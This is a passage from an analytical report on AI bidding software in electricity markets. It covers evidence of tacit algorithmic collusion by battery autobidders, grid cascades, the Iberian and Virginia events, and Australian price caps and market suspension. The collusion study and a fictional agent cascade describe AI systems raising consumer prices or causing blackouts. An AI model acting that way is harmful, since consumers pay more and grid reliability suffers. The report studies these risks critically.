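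Suppose the lower offer would have earned the owner A$100 more but cost other owners with the same software A$150 by bringing the price down. An owner who cares only about its own profit should have made that offer. Leaving the energy unsold makes sense if the decision gives competitors' profits a weight λ for which

100 − λ × 150 ≤ 0

that is, a λ of at least 0.67. At λ = 0 the owner ignores its competitors' profits, and at λ = 1 it counts them as fully as its own.

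Eschenbaum ran 49,481 such recalculations and looked for the λ that left the least profit unexplained. The test could cover only Autobidder and Mosaic. For both, λ was close to 1 when one supplier's software controlled about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Below 30%, he found no sign that the software took competitors' profits into account. Above 70%, too few of these batteries belonged to different owners for a reliable estimate.

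He estimates the cost to consumers at A$5.5 million a year and the median price increase in the affected intervals at A$1.28 per MWh. That is small for a national market, but he changed only one battery's offer at a time, and the battery fleet has grown since.

Several checks support the finding:

- Eschenbaum replaced the batteries that shared software with groups of similar capacity that used other software. None of 500 such groups explained the unsold energy as well.
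- The effect was strongest in offers sent within 15 minutes of dispatch, when owners had good forecasts, so hindsight is an unlikely explanation.
- When he applied the method to batteries that belonged to the same owner, it found a λ of about 1, as it should.

Costs that Eschenbaum couldn't see are a more serious problem. For most groups of intervals, a hidden cost would have to be at least A$11 per MWh to explain the owners' behaviour. That is roughly the largest possible error in his estimates of the stored energy's value. For Mosaic at shares of 30% to 40%, a hidden cost of A$8 per MWh would be enough, yet Eschenbaum writes in the paper's conclusion that every group passed this check. The paper's main chart also shows that counting competitors' profits removes at most about 30% of the unexplained behaviour, so most of it has some other cause.

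The study doesn't show how the software would produce this effect, but it could do so without anyone programming it to protect other customers' profits. For example, a forecasting model trained on past prices might have learned that prices drop when many batteries sell at once, and treat each battery's sales as a sign that the others will sell too. The software would then limit each battery's sales as if that battery alone moved the price as much as the whole fleet does. This wouldn't be tacit collusion in the usual sense, since no owner would be watching or punishing another, but consumers would still pay more.

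Eschenbaum also assumes that owners rarely override the software. If traders often changed the offers themselves, part of the effect could come from their decisions. The study is recent, and other researchers would need to repeat it with the suppliers' own records before its numbers could be considered settled.

### The Australian dispute

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, had already warned about this risk in a staff paper, *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*. McArdle (2025) notes in *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* that the paper dates from July 2024 but the commission published it only in September 2025. McArdle has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that makes electricity market software and has invested in a forecasting business.

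According to the staff paper, several features of the Australian market make it suited to collusion. Every megawatt-hour is the same, customers barely respond to price, and the ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023. The companies also bid against each other in an auction every five minutes and have a great deal of public data about one another.

The main concern in the paper is that each generator could withhold a little of its capacity. Suppose a generator with costs of A$60 per MWh prices 50 of its 500 MW too high to sell. If the market price stays at A$100, it loses 50 × A$40 = A$2,000 an hour in profit. If its rivals do the same and the price rises to A$110, it gains 450 × A$10 = A$4,500 an hour on the power it still sells, which more than covers the loss.

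Fixed-price contracts weaken this incentive. If the generator has already sold 400 MW at a fixed price, the higher market price adds only A$500 and the plan loses money. But if prices stay high, new contracts also become more expensive, which weakens the protection.

The paper also claims that paying every seller the same price makes collusion harder than paying each seller its own offer. Economists disagree about this. Eschenbaum cites Natalia Fabra's finding that a single price can make collusion easier in repeated auctions, because undercutting is less tempting. In the 150 MW example at the start of this section, A already sold everything it could at B's high price, so it had nothing to gain by undercutting.

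The staff paper contains no evidence that Australian algorithms have colluded. It relies on simulations such as Calvano's and on findings from other industries, including the German petrol stations, where average margins rose by 9%, and by 29% in postcodes with two stations. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that the price averaged A$478 per MWh when batteries set it in the June quarter of 2025, nearly three times the average when gas plants set it. Batteries save their energy for the most expensive hours, so this difference isn't evidence of collusion either.

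The companies that sell the software reject the warning. In a submission to the Australian government, Fluence (2026) said that algorithmic collusion isn't happening and is unlikely to happen. It argued that its Mosaic software is an optimiser, unlike the learning programs in the research. Tesla (2026) told the government that its Autobidder software can't coordinate with other systems unless people make it. Both companies were arguing against new rules for their own products, though Tesla offered to help design independent checks that bidding algorithms act separately.

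Fluence's point about optimisers is a good reply to Calvano and to Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, whose results depend on learning, but a weaker one to Eschenbaum, who found his effect in Mosaic and Autobidder as they are. Both submissions date from January 2026, before his study came out.

In Currently Speaking's *Bidding algorithms*, Declan Kelly, whose employer the article doesn't name, argues that collusion in this market may be impossible. He writes that battery owners have different contracts and aims, and that one that stops coordinating with the others can make more money. Different aims do make coordination harder. But competitors can remove the extra profit by retaliating, so the chance to earn it protects the market from collusion only where they can't or won't retaliate.

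Fluence, Tesla and Kelly expect new battery owners to make the market more competitive. Fluence estimates that by the end of 2027, companies new to this kind of bidding will control about 40% of a 10.5 GW battery fleet. More owners should weaken ordinary market power, but they would do little to reduce the risk of collusion through shared software if most of them bought it from the same two suppliers. In its *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper*, the Justice and Equity Centre asked the energy regulator to monitor implicit collusion through AI bidding.

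Home batteries could also help, according to the staff paper, by selling power when prices rise. Suppose households near generators A and B have 60 MW of batteries that sell at €40 or more. At €60, the two generators would share the remaining 40 MW and make a combined profit of €1,600. Just under €40, they could sell all 100 MW and make nearly €2,000. The batteries would lower the collusive price by a third, though it would still be almost twice the cost of generation.

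Home batteries also run out after a few hours, and most owners would leave the selling to software. Kelly thinks Australia could have 60 GW of small batteries by 2050, including those in cars. If a few companies' programs controlled most of that capacity, households would own the batteries but wouldn't decide independently when to sell.

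## How market-driven actions can contribute to a blackout

Programs that decide when batteries sell power also decide when large amounts of it start and stop flowing. A price change can make thousands of devices act in the same minute, and the grid has to absorb the sudden change in power flow whether or not the trades made sense. Such a change alone rarely does more than disturb the grid's frequency for a few minutes. It becomes dangerous when other equipment disconnects to protect itself, which makes the disturbance larger.

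### How a cascade grows

A cascade is a sequence in which each failure or disconnection causes the next. It starts with a disturbance, such as the failure of a power station. Frequency or voltage then leaves its normal range, and protection equipment disconnects plants, lines or customers. If those disconnections widen the gap between supply and demand, the disturbance grows and the sequence repeats.

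Each disconnection can make sense for the equipment involved, because high voltage can destroy an inverter and running at the wrong speed can break a turbine. Disconnections become a problem when many devices have similar settings and disconnect together.

Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. A long line carrying little current supplies reactive power, so voltages tend to rise when flows drop.

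### The frequency equation

When supply and demand suddenly differ, the frequency starts to change at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

- f₀ is the normal frequency, 50 or 60 hertz.
- ΔP is the sudden imbalance in megawatts, positive for a surplus and negative for a shortage.
- S is the combined rating of all the machines turning in step with the grid, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are close to megawatts for this purpose.
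- H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the rotors' kinetic energy could supply the machines' full rated power.

H × S is therefore the total kinetic energy in the rotors. The 2 appears because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

The table applies the formula to a sudden 2,000 MW change on two 50-hertz grids. The H and S values are assumptions chosen to give round numbers.

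| | Large grid | Small grid |
|---|---|---|
| S (MVA) | 250,000 | 10,000 |
| H (seconds) | 4 | 4 |
| Kinetic energy (MW-seconds) | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Initial change (Hz per second) | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Time to move 0.2 Hz at that rate (seconds) | 4 | 0.16 |

The first reserves have a few seconds to respond on the large grid, but only a fraction of a second on the small one, before the frequency moves by 0.2 hertz, the threshold at which German protection equipment acts.

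The formula gives only the initial rate of change in frequency. Inertia slows the change but can't close the gap between supply and demand. The size of the final change depends on reserves and on how customers' equipment responds. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronic inverters and add nothing to H × S unless programmed to imitate a rotor. If solar power replaces half the rotating machines, the same imbalance changes the frequency twice as fast.

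Suppose the small grid loses a plant producing 800 MW. The frequency falls by 0.5 hertz per second (ignoring the loss of the failed plant's inertia) and reaches 49.5 hertz after one second. If inverters at solar farms producing 600 MW disconnect at that level, the shortage grows to 1,400 MW and the frequency falls by 0.875 hertz per second. About 0.6 seconds later it reaches 49 hertz, the level at which relays start disconnecting customers. Cutting off 1,400 MW of demand stops the fall, but the inverters' settings have nearly doubled the number of customers without power.

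### Where prices enter

Because trades cover fixed periods, many plants change their output when one period ends and the next begins. The market balances total energy within each period but does not limit how quickly a plant changes its output between periods.

Negative prices can have a similar effect. When the first negative-price period starts, software may shut down every solar farm in the price zone that would have to pay to keep producing. Even if the auction has scheduled other plants to replace the energy, those plants may be hundreds of kilometres away, so flows on the lines change abruptly.

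The loss of solar output can also raise the voltage. Many solar farms run at a fixed power factor, so they absorb reactive power in proportion to their output. If farms absorb 0.2 Mvar of reactive power per MW of output, a cut of 500 MW removes 100 Mvar of absorption. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that European investigators cited solar cuts after negative prices as an example of rapid changes that stress the grid, particularly when the power factor is fixed.

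Batteries can produce the largest swing for their size. A 1,000 MW fleet that switches from full charge to full discharge changes the balance by 2,000 MW, the amount in the table. If the switch takes five minutes, reserves have to offset 400 MW a minute. If every battery switches within a second, nearly the full 2,000 MW reaches the grid at once. The Dutch reserve swings and the Belgian simulation show how a shared imbalance price could set off such a reversal.

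Data centres add a different risk because they can switch to backup power when the grid voltage dips. Owners could also program them to leave the grid when power is expensive, but voltage, not price, triggered the large transfers to backup power that investigators have documented.

### Frequency deviations when schedules change

Europe's grid frequency often jumps around the full hour. Engineers call these movements deterministic frequency deviations because they recur at predictable times. Suppose demand rises steadily from 40,000 to 44,000 MW between 06:00 and 07:00, while plants have sold, and produce, a constant 42,000 MW for the whole hour. The grid then has a surplus of 2,000 MW at 06:00 and a shortage of 2,000 MW just before 07:00. With quarter-hour schedules, the largest gap would be only 500 MW. Real plants take a few minutes to change output, which makes the steps in output more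 gradual but doesn't remove them.

Celi Cortés, Koltermann and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic grid frequency deviations and the provision of frequency containment reserve*, measured how these deviations changed between 2014 and 2023. They used second-by-second frequency data for continental Europe to calculate the difference between the highest and lowest peaks within five minutes of each full hour, then separated the long-term trend from daily, weekly and yearly patterns. Large deviations became 37% more common over the decade, and the trend added 0.01 hertz to their size.

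That increase is small compared with the 0.2 hertz at which protection begins to act, but it can become dangerous if a failure happens at the same moment. In January 2019, a large schedule-change deviation coincided with a technical fault, and the frequency moved 0.192 hertz from its target, the worst deviation since 2006. The recurring swings also use up reserves meant for failures and weaken the grid's ability to damp oscillations, in which power surges back and forth between regions.

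A price can make it worthwhile for a plant to run in the next hour, but the jump occurs because the market's timetable leads many plants to change output around the same minute. Equipment settings determine how steep the jump is. A coal plant may need several minutes to change its output, while a battery can do so almost exactly when a trading period starts or ends. But battery owners could program gradual changes, and batteries that provide reserves can respond to a frequency deviation within milliseconds. Faster equipment could therefore either sharpen the jumps or reduce them.

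The steps come from scheduled trading, not from operators, though operators could require plants to change output more gradually. Researchers had already identified this cause in 2009, when they proposed such a requirement. The pattern predates today's autobidders and can be explained without AI.

Some earlier studies found that shorter trading periods had reduced the deviations. The data of Celi Cortés and colleagues end before the European day-ahead auction switched to quarter-hours, so the increase they found may not have continued.

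### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for 16 hours. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the investigation by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel found no single cause and published its final report on 20 March 2026. The timeline below draws on the panel's media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and on Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

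| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power oscillates, mainly on the Iberian Peninsula |
| 12:19–12:22 | Distant parts of the European grid swing slowly against each other |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, along with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
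| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

The three groups of plants in the table were producing 2,010 MW, almost the same as the sudden change in the worked example. The peninsula was still connected to the continental grid, where losing that much power changes the frequency slowly. The disconnections spread because of rising voltage instead. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused the next plant to disconnect.

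Automatic systems then cut off customers, as they should when the frequency falls. But disconnecting customers can't restore the reactive power absorption that was lost, and it lightens the flows on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that the peninsula would have fallen out of step even with more inertia. The frequency equation therefore explains little about why this blackout began.

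**Market signals.** Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes an otherwise typical spring morning, with solar and wind output rising, day-ahead prices falling and Spain exporting up to 5 GW. In the last minute before the first large disconnection, big renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW. Because they ran at a fixed power factor, they also absorbed less reactive power while voltages were already rising.

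The main open question about the market's role is whether prices prompted that reduction. Power Magazine lists schedule changes that cause fast ramps among the weaknesses that interacted in the blackout. The panel's briefing also warns that some plants changed output so fast that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. But the briefing's simplified diagram of root causes doesn't include prices or trading, and its warning about solar cuts after negative prices is a general recommendation.

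An early analysis by the US research institute EPRI (2025) found a frequency step of about 0.05 hertz at 12:30, the start of a new quarter-hour. EPRI suggested that the step might reflect a change of market interval, an instruction to reduce output, or a plant disconnecting. In a separate assessment, EPRI noted that schedule changes on the hour had contributed to past oscillations. These observations make it plausible that market activity contributed, but neither links a particular price to the plants that reduced output at 12:32.

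The evidence about equipment settings is much stronger. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, above the usual European limit of 420 kV, while some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV. This left no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which those generators could disconnect. Protection systems at some plants acted below the required level, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

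Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could barely observe, also disconnected when the voltage rose. Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but several large ones often failed to provide the required reactive power, and Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty for this.

To damp the earlier oscillations, the Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected lines within Spain. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) identifies this overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage as the direct cause of the blackout.

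Spanish operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. They had disconnected some of them a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand, and the voltage rose too fast for them to do it in time. The Spanish system operator responded that "Red Eléctrica did not fail", according to Enlit. The panel's mandate didn't include assigning liability.

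Neither ENTSO-E's summary nor the panel's briefing lists an AI system among the causes. The automation they describe consists of protection relays, inverters and plant controls that follow fixed settings. This doesn't rule out that bidding software contributed to the output changes before the collapse. pv magazine reports that the panel couldn't find the cause of some disconnections because data was missing.

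### Data centres that left the grid in Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230 kV power line from lightning failed in an area with many data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, reconstructed what followed in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

When a line fails, automatic controls usually disconnect and then try to reconnect it, because many faults disappear within a second. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. Controls at the two ends of the line made their later attempts at different times, which led to six faults in 82 seconds. Protection cleared every fault in less than a tenth of a second, as designed, but nearby voltage dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal during each one.

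Data centres keep batteries or flywheels to power their computers through such dips. Many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some also count the dips, and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid when the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60.

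With less demand, the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, so operators disconnected capacitors, which supply reactive power, to bring it down. There was no blackout.

NERC's account involves no price signal. The data centres disconnected because the line was set to make repeated attempts to reconnect, and their equipment was set to switch to backup power after a certain number of voltage dips. Operators had not expected such a loss because planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of power stations rather than customers. No AI system decided to disconnect. Some of the computers may have been running AI models, but a simple counter would have switched them to backup power whatever they were computing.

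Later events were larger, including one in February 2025, when another group of data centres in the same region disconnected from the grid. PJM, the system operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts that loss at about 1,500 MW, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports that NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW. NERC (2026) concluded that planning studies had not predicted the losses, and in May 2026 it issued an alert requiring grid companies to take seven actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the reductions and oscillations happen within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond.

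On 22 July 2026, a wire came loose from a 230 kV line in northern Virginia and caused another fault. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives PJM's account together with preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. Their departure raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage led others using 1,099 MW to leave as well. (PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, less than the sum of the two waves, so at least one of these figures will probably change.)

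The second wave of disconnections makes this event a small cascade. A fault disturbed the voltage, data centres disconnected to protect themselves, and the resulting high voltage caused more of them to disconnect. The cascade stopped because automatic equipment and operators lowered the voltage. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and customers returned to the grid within half an hour.

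Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. If the rise in frequency is proportional to the lost demand, the two Virginia events suggest that losing 2,000 MW would raise the frequency of the eastern US grid by about 0.05 or 0.06 hertz. That fits the large-grid example, in which reserves have time to act, and suggests that local voltage is the more immediate danger when data centres disconnect from such a large grid. PJM's committee chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early, a problem that new ride-through rules would address.

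### From these events to an AI-driven collapse

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with a fictional collapse set in July 2028. A bug at an internet provider leads companies' AI agents to start servers at other cloud firms, whose agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock out new customers. The companies switch to computers on their own premises, electricity demand jumps, and the utilities' AI agents impose rolling blackouts.

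The electrical part of the story could happen only if utilities let agents decide which customers lose power. In Spain and Portugal, automatic equipment disconnected customers according to emergency plans written in advance. During the 2021 Texas crisis, people at the system operator ordered the cuts. The Virginia data centres also differed from those in the story, because they suddenly took less power from the grid rather than more.

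Each agent in the story does roughly what its owner wanted, and the harm comes from their combined actions. The real events were similar in that respect, since the reconnecting line and the dip counters in Virginia each worked as designed. But those devices couldn't interpret a situation or change their plans. Engineers can read their settings and calculate in advance what they will do together, which would be much harder with agents that adapt to one another.

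A more realistic route from the market to a blackout would require only an ordinary optimiser and badly set protection. The optimiser could cut the output of many solar farms when the price turned negative, and the protection could then disconnect enough plants to cause a blackout. Investigators have documented fast output changes and protective disconnections, but none of the investigations described here traced a blackout to a bidding program. To do that, investigators would need to know which instruction made each plant change its output, and when. pv magazine reports that after the Iberian blackout, some of those asked about earlier disconnections had no fault records to give the panel.

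## Price caps, trading halts and market suspension

A circuit breaker is a rule fixed in advance that caps prices, or pauses or suspends trading, when prices or conditions cross a threshold. Circuit breakers can limit the damage from extreme prices, which last for hours or days, but a grid can collapse within seconds, which is too fast for any market rule to help.

| Breaker | Trigger | Action | Who decides | How trading resumes |
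|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order limit | An order's price or size is out of range | Rejects or flags the order | Exchange software | The firm sends a corrected order |
| Intraday halt | Usually a technical fault | Stops matching orders | Exchange staff | The exchange announces a restart |
| Day-ahead price cap | Offers and demand would meet above the cap | Holds the price at the cap | The auction's algorithm | The next auction runs as usual |
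| Cumulative threshold (Australia) | A week's prices add up to too much | Imposes a much lower cap | The system operator, by formula | The cap ends at 04:00 once the sum has fallen |
| Market suspension (Australia) | The operator can't run the market under its rules | Replaces market prices with a published schedule | The system operator, by judgement | The operator restores market prices, then lifts the suspension |

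### Limits on orders and prices

An order limit catches a mistake only if it applies to the part of the order that is wrong. In Finland in 2023, the price range did not stop a mistaken order that was far too large, because its price was within the range. An intraday halt is less targeted, since it stops every firm from trading, including firms trying to correct their schedules before delivery.

In January 2023, ACER set the price cap in Europe's day-ahead auction at €4,000 per MWh, with a floor of −€500. If the price in any zone exceeds 70% of the cap (€2,800 for a €4,000 cap) on two days within 30, the cap rises by €500 four weeks later. The cap therefore limits the damage from a single bad auction but doesn't protect buyers from a long shortage. The intraday market's limit is €9,999.

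FERC's Order No. 831 caps most offers at $1,000 per MWh in PJM and the other organised US markets that FERC regulates. A plant can offer more if it shows that its costs, including fuel, are higher, but the operator counts at most $2,000 per MWh of those costs when it calculates the price. Extra charges during a shortage can push the price above either figure. Texas sets its own rules, and lowered its cap from $9,000 to $5,000 per MWh after the 2021 crisis.

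Australia's cap is far higher, at A$23,200 per MWh from July 2026 to June 2027, according to the AEMC. Plants that run for only a few hours a year depend on such prices. The Australian Energy Council represents large generators and retailers, and its *Reliability Review* argues that high caps also push buyers to fix their prices in advance. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission to AEMC’s Reliability Panel in response to the 2026 Reliability Standard* (2025) counters that household solar panels and batteries, along with other reforms, have made the cap less important for investment, and that a lower one would save consumers money. The AEMC Reliability Panel's *2026 RSSR* (2026) sides with the industry and recommends a cap of A$22,800 in 2022 dollars, which would rise with inflation.

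### Adding up a week of prices

A retailer that can survive one hour at A$23,200 per MWh might not survive ten, so Australia also limits the sum of prices over a week. After every five-minute interval, the operator, AEMO, adds up each region's prices from the previous 2,016 intervals, or seven days. If the total exceeds the cumulative price threshold, currently A$2,225,900 (an average of A$1,104 per MWh over the week), a much lower administered price cap applies.

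Suppose the price stays at the market cap for two and a half hours (30 intervals) during the evening peak on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and is A$100 the rest of the time. Each interval at the cap adds A$23,100 more to the sum than an interval at A$100.

| Time | Intervals at A$23,200 in the past week | Rolling sum (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday afternoon | 0 | 201,600 |
| After Monday's peak | 30 | 894,600 |
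| After Tuesday's peak | 60 | 1,587,600 |
| Wednesday, 27 intervals into the peak | 87 | 2,211,300 |
| Five minutes later | 88 | 2,234,400 |

The sum crosses the threshold ten minutes before Wednesday's peak ends. If the administered cap is A$600, the level Australia adopted in December 2022, a 100 MW plant then earns A$5,000 in five minutes instead of about A$193,000. The operator keeps adding the uncapped prices to the sum, which reaches A$2,280,600 by the end of the peak. The next Monday evening, the previous Monday's peak starts to drop out of the seven-day window. The sum falls below the threshold after three intervals, and the administered cap ends at 04:00 on Tuesday.

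### June 2022: the caps take effect

Australia's main test of these rules came in June 2022, when the administered cap was A$300 and the threshold A$1,359,100. The timeline below is from AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022). A direction is a legally binding order to a plant. Most of the directions in the timeline required plants to make their capacity available.

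| Date | Event | Capacity directed (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Bidding changes as some regions approach the threshold | 260 |
| 12 June | Queensland crosses the threshold | 260 |
| 13 June | New South Wales, South Australia and Victoria cross it | 3,544 |
| 14 June | The cable from Tasmania stops exporting to the mainland | about 4,700 |
| 15 June | AEMO suspends the market in all regions at 14:00 | 4,945 |
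| 23 June | The dispatch engine sets prices again from 04:00 | 0 |
| 24 June | The suspension ends at 14:00 | 0 |

The shortage began before any cap applied. Coal suppliers had delivered less than promised, gas was scarce, and the weather was unusually cold. By 14 June about 6.6 GW of large generating units were out of service, a fifth of peak winter demand.

Gas was trading at A$30–50 per gigajoule. At A$40, a gas turbine that turns 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity spends

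3.6 ÷ 0.35 × A$40 = A$411 per MWh

on fuel alone (a megawatt-hour is 3.6 gigajoules). With the price capped at A$300, it loses A$111 on every megawatt-hour. A plant with 50% efficiency spends A$288 and just about covers its fuel. Owners with little coal or diesel left had a further reason to hold back, since they might need the fuel more a few days later.

When the cap took effect in Queensland, generators there withdrew offers. AEMO's chief executive later said that owners had bid about a quarter of the mainland's generating fleet as unavailable. Owners could claim compensation for costs above the cap, but only afterwards, and the AEMC didn't settle the first claims until December.

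The cap in Queensland also helped push its neighbours over the threshold. When a region exports power to one under the administered cap, the operator also scales down the exporting region's price, because it would otherwise pay more for that power than it collects. Generators in New South Wales therefore received A$300 or less, but the uncapped price still counted towards their region's weekly sum. The uncapped price there rose to extreme levels after the withdrawals in Queensland, and three more regions crossed the threshold the next evening.

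Low prices also led customers to cut their demand less. On 10 June, large users in New South Wales and Victoria had cut theirs by about 630 MW at the evening peak, but they had much less reason to do so once the price was capped at A$300.

The Australian Energy Council's *AEMO Market Suspension Report* (2022) says that the price-capping rules "greatly inflamed" an already tight situation. The council's members include owners of the plants concerned, but the timing supports its claim, and AEMO says that withdrawals after the cap led directly to a severe shortage of reserves on 13 June. However, the cap can't explain the missing coal or the broken units. It also can't fully explain the change in bids on 10 June, two days before the threshold was crossed, because 700 MW of Queensland plant went out of service that day. Without the cap, retailers that had not fixed their purchase prices could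 have paid up to A$15,100 per MWh, and some might have failed.

Nothing in this explanation requires AI. A person with a calculator could see that a plant was losing money at A$300.

### Why AEMO suspended the market

AEMO replaced the missing offers by directing plants to run. Its staff worked out most of these directions by hand and entered them into the dispatch engine as constraints. Soon the constraints began to conflict, and the engine couldn't satisfy them all. Staff normally have to resolve one or two intervals with conflicting constraints manually each year, but in June 2022 there were about 200 in three days. AEMO's *Market suspension FAQs June 2022* (2022) says that at times up to half of all intervals needed manual work.

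AEMO needed the prices that the engine failed to calculate, because the rules required them for the weekly sum. Most of them would have been above the cap, so nobody would have paid them. Because AEMO was intervening, it also had to estimate what each price would have been without its directions. In New South Wales this estimate reached the A$15,100 market cap in 56% of intervals between the start of the Queensland cap and the suspension. The weekly sum there passed A$8 million, about six times the threshold, so the administered cap was not going to end soon.

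On 15 June, AEMO concluded that it could no longer run the market under the rules and suspended it. High prices alone would not have been legal grounds for suspension.

The fallback price came from a schedule that AEMO publishes two weeks ahead and updates every week, and it couldn't exceed A$300. The fallback dispatch was largely manual. Staff phoned plant owners every day to ask how much fuel they had, planned output 24 hours ahead, and told owners by early afternoon which plants they would probably need. They still used the dispatch engine to send targets, but it overrode some of their limits whenever it detected a shortage or an overloaded line. From about 16 June, staff marked plants as unable to follow instructions, which stopped the engine from changing their output.

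The suspension made dispatch manageable but didn't bring the offers back. On 13 June, between 1 and 3 GW of capacity that could technically run was not offered to the market, compared with between 6 and 11 GW on 21 June, during the suspension. On 17 June, an underestimated rise in evening demand and a lack of fast reserves let the frequency drop to 49.79 hertz. AEMO normally has at least 220 MW of the reserve that continuously corrects frequency upward, but in one interval it could get only 58 MW.

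Even so, no customer was disconnected involuntarily. AEMO issued 483 notices about directions and paid large users to cut their demand on three occasions. A market in this state would probably have had power cuts without people able to take over the schedule.

### Restarting the market, and the bill

AEMO restarted the market in stages. It ran the normal pricing process alongside the fallback for 24 hours, then used the engine's prices while the suspension was still formally in force, and lifted the suspension about a day and a half later. Before lifting it, AEMO required that the engine was finding workable solutions, the remaining directions were manageable, and the crisis was unlikely to return within 24 hours.

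The restart exposed a software fault. From 04:00 on 23 June, AEMO's systems published a price of zero for all the reserves that control frequency, although the engine had calculated the correct prices. AEMO worried that owners would withdraw these reserves as well. It corrected the prices from 08:00 but found no legal basis for changing the earlier ones, so they stayed at zero.

Compensation and emergency payments came to about A$231 million. The first three rows below are from AEMO's *June 2022 NEM Events* (2023), and the last category is from AEMC's *June 2022 administered pricing event*, which gives the final awards as of September 2024.

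| Payment | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Large users that cut demand under emergency contracts | 82.3 |
| Plants under direction | 18.3 |
| Costs above the suspension prices | 94.8 |
| Costs above the administered cap | 35.7 |
| **Total** | **231.1** |

Electricity retailers paid most of this cost. In New South Wales, the cost by June 2023 was equivalent to A$54 per megawatt-hour used during the event. Owners recovered most of what they claimed under the suspension scheme. AEMO's *NEM suspension costs lower than expected* reports additional claims of A$98.4 million, and AEMO paid A$87.6 million on top of its provisional payments. By contrast, owners withdrew many of their claims under the administered cap.

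AEMC's *Calculating the cumulative price* (2026) changes how the weekly sum is calculated in two ways from November 2028. When a region exports to a neighbour whose prices are capped, the sum will use the price that generators actually receive, so one region's cap is less likely to trigger another's. The sum will also exclude prices from the suspension schedule and use prices from earlier intervals instead. In June 2022, low schedule prices gradually replaced the extreme ones, so the sum fell below the threshold whether or not the shortage was over.

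AEMO opposed the second change, arguing that the schedule prices should count because firms actually pay them. The AEMC replied that retailers need protection if the shortage outlasts the suspension. Had its rule applied in 2022, the administered cap would have stayed in force for several days after the suspension ended. That protects retailers, but if the cap is still below the cost of fuel, generators have the same reason to withdraw as before.

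### Why a power market can't simply pause

US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The pause gives investors time to check the news and find cash.

Customers keep using power when trading halts, so a power market also needs a fallback schedule and a fallback price, either of which can do harm. Australia's fallback price was too low to cover some plants' costs. In Texas in 2021, regulators set the price at the cap and the grid operator kept it there too long.

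A fallback auction can also produce extreme prices. In June 2024, a technical fault at EPEX SPOT disconnected its day-ahead auction from the rest of Europe's. EPEX SPOT ran a separate German auction instead, and the price for one hour exceeded €2,300 per MWh, although Germany had no comparable shortage of power. Many buyers and sellers had placed their orders elsewhere or could not reach the replacement auction in time.

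The comparison with shares works better for electricity futures, because a pause in futures trading doesn't affect which plants run. A pause could give a firm time to borrow money for a margin call, but a firm that needs to reduce its risk can't trade until the market reopens.

### What an autobidder does near the threshold

Anyone can add up Australia's published prices and see how close a region is to the threshold. Suppose three more intervals at A$23,200/MWh would trigger the A$600/MWh cap, and a 100 MW battery has 100 MWh stored. It can sell 25 MWh during those intervals for A$580,000 and the other 75 MWh under the cap for A$45,000. If it waits until the cap applies, all 100 MWh will earn only A$60,000. An optimiser that includes the threshold in its price forecast will sell at once. One that leaves it out may hold energy back in the expectation of prices above the cap.

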